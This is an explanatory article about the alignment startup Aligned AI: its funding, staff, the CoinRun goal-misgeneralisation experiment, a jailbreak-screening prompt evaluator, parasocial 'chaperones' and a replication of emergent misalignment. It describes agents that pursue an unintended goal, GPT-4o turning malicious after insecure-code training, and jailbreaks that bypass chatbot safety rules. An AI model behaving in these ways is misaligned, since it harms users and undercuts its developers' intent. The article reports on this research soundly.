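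Conjecture's founders also took precautions against their investors. They held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and Conjecture said they had told investors that they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public. A for-profit company could also receive charitable money. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $457,380 for Conjecture to host the London extension of a training programme for alignment researchers, work that few customers would pay for.

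### What changed by 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had grown so large that even charities stood to gain from its stock market listing. Its success shows that a company founded out of concern about AI safety can attract a great deal of money. It is weak evidence that businesses will buy alignment separately from a specialist, because Anthropic's customers pay for the AI itself and get alignment as part of it.

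Nonprofits had also become much richer. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment research group, announced a large nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research and was previously chief scientist at the institute, explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a startup run by a friend and former colleague had launched as Sequent about a month before the nonprofit did.

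Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms, although it won't match the shares that frontier labs offer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months.

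This weakens Gorman's point about recruitment, at least for charities with a donor of that size, but it has less bearing on her question about everybody else. Resolution wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier, so even the labs were not simply building the research in. It hopes to do better by working at scale and automating much of its research. It publishes openly by default, after checking for dangerous uses, so its work will reach smaller developers if they read it and choose to apply it.

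Resolution also had reasons to stay independent of the labs. If its researchers find that alignment is harder than people hope, they may "need to yell", which is easier from outside. They also feared that inside a lab, urgent work would draw them towards the same few approaches as everyone else. A company that sells to AI developers has a milder version of both problems, because it would be criticising its customers and its sales would influence its research.

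Money also connects the two kinds of organisation. Resolution wrote that the Anthropic listing could bring a large flow of new donations to AI safety. If that happens, earning to give at a frontier lab will have paid for a good deal of alignment research.

### Armstrong's new argument for a company

By August 2026, Armstrong had a different case for the commercial route. In the first part of his two-part argument, he called it "probably the safer route" because it allowed control over dangerous research. He now expected work on value generalisation, his latest name for the programme, to make AI both more capable and better aligned, with no way to separate the two effects. Anyone who succeeded would have to decide whom to trust with the result.

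Armstrong argued that a company could handle this better than an open research programme. It can keep the work secret or patent it, then sell or license it to a trustworthy body, perhaps an international "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. It can attach conditions to a sale. It can also build the aligned systems itself, so that the first AI to generalise well is aligned and the early income goes to people who care about safety. Academic research normally benefits from outside scrutiny and earns more trust from other safety researchers, but Armstrong thought the need for secrecy would remove much of that advantage.

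In 2022 the company was supposed to get alignment methods to everyone else, while in this version it keeps them from most people. The company could meet both aims by selling finished, aligned models and keeping the method secret, and Armstrong's plan includes selling such a model to the public if it is safe. But the plan also includes making the methods available to AI safety researchers, which is hard to reconcile with secrecy. Patents wouldn't keep the methods secret either, because patent applications are normally published.

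The comparison is also a little unfair to nonprofits. A nonprofit can keep research private, and universities routinely license patents. A nonprofit that did both would have most of the control Armstrong wants, without shareholders pressing it to sell.

His first safeguard against that pressure is an independent ethics board that owns the company's intellectual property and can block any use it considers dangerous. He wrote that this solves the problem formally, "which means that it doesn't really solve it". He would also choose staff and investors who care about safety, but even they might come to see the board as fussy and overcautious when its decisions cost them money, and he did not expect to be immune himself. The board would also have little power if the staff could leave together and continue the work elsewhere. OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed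 Sam Altman as chief executive and nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

Armstrong's remedy is a "pivot to immediate profit". If the board judges the main research too dangerous, it takes that research out of the company, which then makes money from partial ideas it had rejected because they did not help with alignment. Staff and investors would still get paid, perhaps sooner than from the long-term research, so they would have less reason to fight the board. That seems plausible for research of uncertain value. It is least convincing if the research is as revolutionary as Armstrong hopes, because the rejected ideas would then be worth far less than the research the board had taken away, and the staff would still know how that research worked.

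## Funding, staff and products after the launch

The founders needed investors to fund the research until customers could. Aligned AI found some investors, built several tools and did well on one research test, but there is no public record of a paying customer.

### Money

Gorman told EnSpire Oxford that she had funded her ideas "through bootstrapping and angel investments". Bootstrapping means using the founders' own money and any early income, and angels are wealthy individuals who buy shares before venture capital funds do. She said that no grants, awards or competitions had helped, and she thought Oxford had fewer funders than London or Silicon Valley. She also said that some investors had expressed interest in investing and then made advances to her, and that she chose not to work with investors who did this.

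The only public figures come from Kahn (2023), whose September *Fortune* article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that the company had recently closed a $730,000 angel round at a valuation of $24 million. The investors bought 3.04% of the company if that valuation includes the new money, or 2.95% if it doesn't. Neither stake is large enough to have taken control from the founders, which matters because the company's public purpose may depend on what its shareholders want.

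The $24 million valuation was extrapolated from the price a few investors paid for a small stake. It is almost no guide to sales, because investors at this stage are mostly betting on the founders and the idea. The $730,000 raised is more informative because it is what the company could spend. It would pay a handful of machine-learning engineers for about a year. Conjecture, the London startup with the most similar plan, had raised nearly fourteen times as much within months of its launch. Kahn did not name the investors, and there is no public sign of a later funding round.

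The company's accounts for 2023, the year of the angel round, were due at Companies House by 30 September 2024. They might not show whether it had any sales, because small British companies could leave the profit and loss account out of their filings.

### People

Aligned AI has not published a headcount. In 2022 it was looking for a principal machine-learning engineer. Gorman later told EnSpire Oxford that Sophia Metz had joined the team. Metz had founded Meltdown, a chain of e-sports bars, and was taking an executive MBA at Oxford, so she brought the kind of business experience that readers of the launch announcement had recommended. Gorman also said the company had lost time when she did not take full leadership.

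Much of the research involved people from elsewhere. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), which describes the company's best-known experiment, has five authors, but only the two founders gave Aligned AI as their affiliation. Alexandre Maranhão was at engineering schools in Brazil and France, and Patrick Leask was at Durham University. Oliver Daniels-Koch, whom Armstrong had listed as a possible respondent in the 2022 question session, was by then at Charles River Analytics, an American research company. These affiliations suggest that the permanent research staff was very small, though they do not show who was on the payroll, since any of the three may have done the work as an intern or contractor before moving on.

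### Why agents ran past the coin

The experiment tested ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. ACE applied the company's two-step plan for lions and huskies to an agent that acts.

CoinRun is a platform game like *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but much simpler. OpenAI researchers introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents play levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin at the far right. Software can generate as many levels as needed. The researchers deliberately made the game easy enough for existing algorithms to learn to play almost perfectly.

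In the original levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that gets the coin also reaches the end. Training on those levels cannot teach the agent which of the two goals its designers meant. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers from DeepMind and several universities trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still played skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to reach the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations because that goal also fitted its training data.

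Armstrong and colleagues first reproduced the fault. They trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, a crude baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin was visible behind it. The team concluded that the agent collected coins only when they lay in its path, and that it probably beat the baseline by avoiding monsters and holes.

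### How ACE chose between two goals

The ACE agent began with the same ambiguous training, then went through four more steps:

1. It explored 50 levels with the coin moved, mostly heading right, and stored images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
2. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
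3. A human overseer compared two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and picked the correct one.
4. The agent practised for 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates instead of having the human choose between them. This is a small working example of the caution Armstrong had described to Filan.

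| Agent | Help with the new levels | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves right | None | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE | Images without rewards, one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The team described the last result as a more than four-fold improvement, comparing ACE's gain over blindly running right (16.20) with the standard agent's (3.63). That is a fair way to compare the gains. In total, ACE collected about a fifth more coins than the standard agent.

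The press coverage made the result sound a little more clear-cut than it was. The 59% score belongs to a standard agent that the team trained itself, though Kahn attributed it to the previous best software. Kahn also described the baseline as random actions, but it never goes left. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the 2021 research, which used a different baseline. Aligned AI's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, credited ACE with going for the coin "even without new reward information", but a person who picks the right image gives the agent some information about the reward, even if only one bit. The score without that help is 65%.

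ACE still missed the coin in 28% of the levels. The team did not work out how many misses came from a faulty goal and how many from poor play. Poor play is a plausible cause, because the agent had only 100,000 time steps to practise fetching coins from odd places, while the standard agent had trained at running right for 200 million. In one level, the standard agent got stuck against the wall but the ACE agent turned back for the coin, so it was pursuing the right goal in at least that level.

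### How much the test proves

A developer who foresees the problem can use a much simpler remedy, which is to vary the training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. ACE is therefore useful mainly for ambiguities that nobody noticed in time. CoinRun is an imperfect test of that, since the experimenters knew about the ambiguity and knew that it involved two possible goals. An agent in a more complex environment might have thousands of candidate goals, and a person could not choose among them by comparing two pictures.

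It also needed 50 visits to the new kind of level. Armstrong told Kahn that he saw good progress with half as many and wanted to reduce the number to zero, so that a system would find the right goal the first time it encountered something unfamiliar. The company hoped to use ACE in robots and self-driving cars, where this matters a great deal because a car has to respond correctly to the first jaywalker it encounters.

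Outsiders could not easily check the method. ACE was proprietary, with a patent pending, and the write-up describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it works. The write-up cites two published methods that train models to rely on different features, and places ACE in the same family. The team believed nobody had yet applied this approach to agents that learn from reward. They did not adapt either published method to CoinRun for comparison, so the experiment shows that some method of this kind helps, but not that ACE is better than the published ones.

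One reader questioned the result more generally, arguing that an AI that can do science must be able to notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence equally well and find an experiment that separates them. If the coin were moved, such an AI would try both goals or ask someone. An AI that can't do this, the reader argued, is not clever enough to improve itself and so is much less dangerous. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to spot ambiguity, but it doesn't give them a reason to care which goal their designers meant. An AI that already pursues the right-hand wall has no reason to test whether the coin was the intended goal.

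### Tools for language models

The company's other products dealt with chatbots, which became a large market when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The founders had planned to sell to businesses with legal duties on fairness, and two of the tools suited such customers. EquitAI constrains a language model to produce gender-neutral text. faAIr measures a model's gender bias by comparing its outputs for male and female versions of the same kind of input, averaged over many prompts. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that, of the models tested, GPT-4, Databricks' Dolly 2.0 and Stability AI's StableLM-Tuned-Alpha scored as the most biased and the open-source GPT-J as the least. A low score means that gender made little difference to the output, whatever the output's quality.

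The two tools won a CogX prize in September 2023 for reducing algorithmic bias. In slides for the Internet Governance Forum, the company proposed extending EquitAI to racial bias and applying similar methods to image generators such as Midjourney, once it had a way to measure the bias it wanted to remove. EnSpire Oxford mentions another product, ClassifAI, but does not describe it.

The company released its prompt evaluator as open-source software in December 2022. People had quickly found "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. To counter these, Armstrong and Gorman had a second language model read each prompt first and decide whether it was safe to pass on to the chatbot. Their original version told this model to judge prompts as Eliezer Yudkowsky would.

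The company returned to this design in August 2025 with "AI chaperones", which look for parasocial relationships, here meaning a person's one-sided attachment to a chatbot. The subject suited Gorman's long-standing interest in technology that exploits human weaknesses. In *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reread a conversation after every message and assess whether it was parasocial. They ran this check five times after each message and blocked the conversation only if all five answers were yes. They reasoned that a missed warning usually does little harm because the chaperone checks again after the next message, whereas a false alarm interrupts someone who is doing nothing wrong.

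They tested this on 30 invented conversations of 20 messages each. Ten were parasocial, ten had a chatbot that flattered the user without any such attachment, and ten had neither problem. The chaperone blocked all ten parasocial conversations, after 2.2 exchanges on average, and none of the others. One parasocial conversation was recognizable from the first message, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they still trusted.

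Looser rules did much worse. With a majority vote, the chaperone also blocked six of the ten flattering conversations. When a single yes was enough, it blocked nine of those and three of the ordinary ones. The perfect score therefore depended on the strict rule, and 30 conversations are too few to tell how well that rule would work on other conversations. A chaperone that catches only 74% of parasocial conversations would still catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly blocks 14% of harmless conversations would let all twenty through about as often.

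A worse problem is that Claude both wrote and judged the conversations. When asked for a parasocial conversation, Claude tends to include the signs it associates with one, and real users may show them less obviously. (Claude was more willing to write a badly behaved chatbot if the chatbot was called GPT-5.) Rath and colleagues acknowledged that they used synthetic conversations and a single family of evaluators, and they called for trials with real users. Cost is another obstacle, since their design used about ten times as many tokens, the chunks of text a language model processes, as an ordinary chatbot. Using smaller evaluators or stopping at the first no might help.

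The chaperone and the prompt evaluator both rely on a general-purpose model and do not use ACE. The model can already apply concepts like "unsafe" or "parasocial" to new conversations. In 2022 the founders had expected to build much of that ability themselves.

### The post on emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after extra training on only insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. The finding raised the hope that a model might contain a single feature for misalignment, which developers could measure and turn down. Armstrong and Gorman repeated the training and argued against this idea in March, in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*. They thought the training had broken the controls OpenAI had added to make the model polite and consistent,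 so it behaved more like a raw predictor of human text. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, their retrained model answered that it would make kindness mandatory and set up "empathy centers".

If they were right, the altered model should sound more human. They prompted it to behave as if drunk, or to tell a devout man or woman what it thought of God. The believer belonged to one of five religions, including Jedi as a control. They collected 100 responses from each model, and an unmodified GPT-4o judged the altered model's answers far more likely to have a human author. The difference was significant for every religion except Jedi.

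One of the original researchers found the post frustrating. The team had already reported that the altered models were less coherent and only sometimes misaligned. The researcher wrote that the important comparison was with control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code with an innocent educational purpose, and Armstrong and Gorman had not run their test on those. The two agreed that the comparison was worth looking into. They had already conceded that their hypothesis did not explain why the secure-code model lost coherence without becoming misaligned.

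Later evidence mostly went against Armstrong and Gorman. Owain Evans, who led the original research, said in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that his team had also found the effect in base models, which have few inhibitions to lose because they have not had the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In June, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) identified a "misaligned persona" feature that controls the effect, which is close to what the pair had doubted existed. Lost inhibitions may still account for some of the odd behaviour they saw, such as the drunken rambling.

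### Customers and adoption

The best evidence of demand is Gorman's remark to Lev-Ram in August 2023 that "we have more inbound sales inquiries than we can service". By her account, the company had enough interest but too few staff. However, she named no customer, and inquiries may not lead to sales. Lev-Ram also described the company as building an alternative to OpenAI, a remarkable ambition for a firm that announced a $730,000 round the following month. The press release about CoinRun predicted a "seismic shift for countless industries", but the outside expert quoted in support had co-founded an advisory firm and had not used ACE.

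Gorman has also advised the EU, the UN, the OECD and the UK Parliament on AI governance, according to London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed her. In autumn 2025 she started her own podcast, *Demystifying Technology*, which Aligned AI (2025) announced on the social network Bluesky. The pilot, dated 17 October, covered AI companions, "chatbot psychosis" and companies' influence over their regulators. The second episode was about how technology companies keep their models opaque.

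*From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) cites the chaperone work. The problem has also attracted wider interest, and *CoMPASS* (2026) introduced a benchmark for how far chatbots encourage parasocial behaviour over many turns. No AI developer has publicly said that it uses a chaperone, ACE or any other Aligned AI product. Developers do use separate models to screen their chatbots' inputs and outputs, as the prompt evaluator did in 2022. Meta released one, Llama Guard, a year later, but it trained a dedicated model for the job, and there is no sign that it got the idea from Aligned AI.
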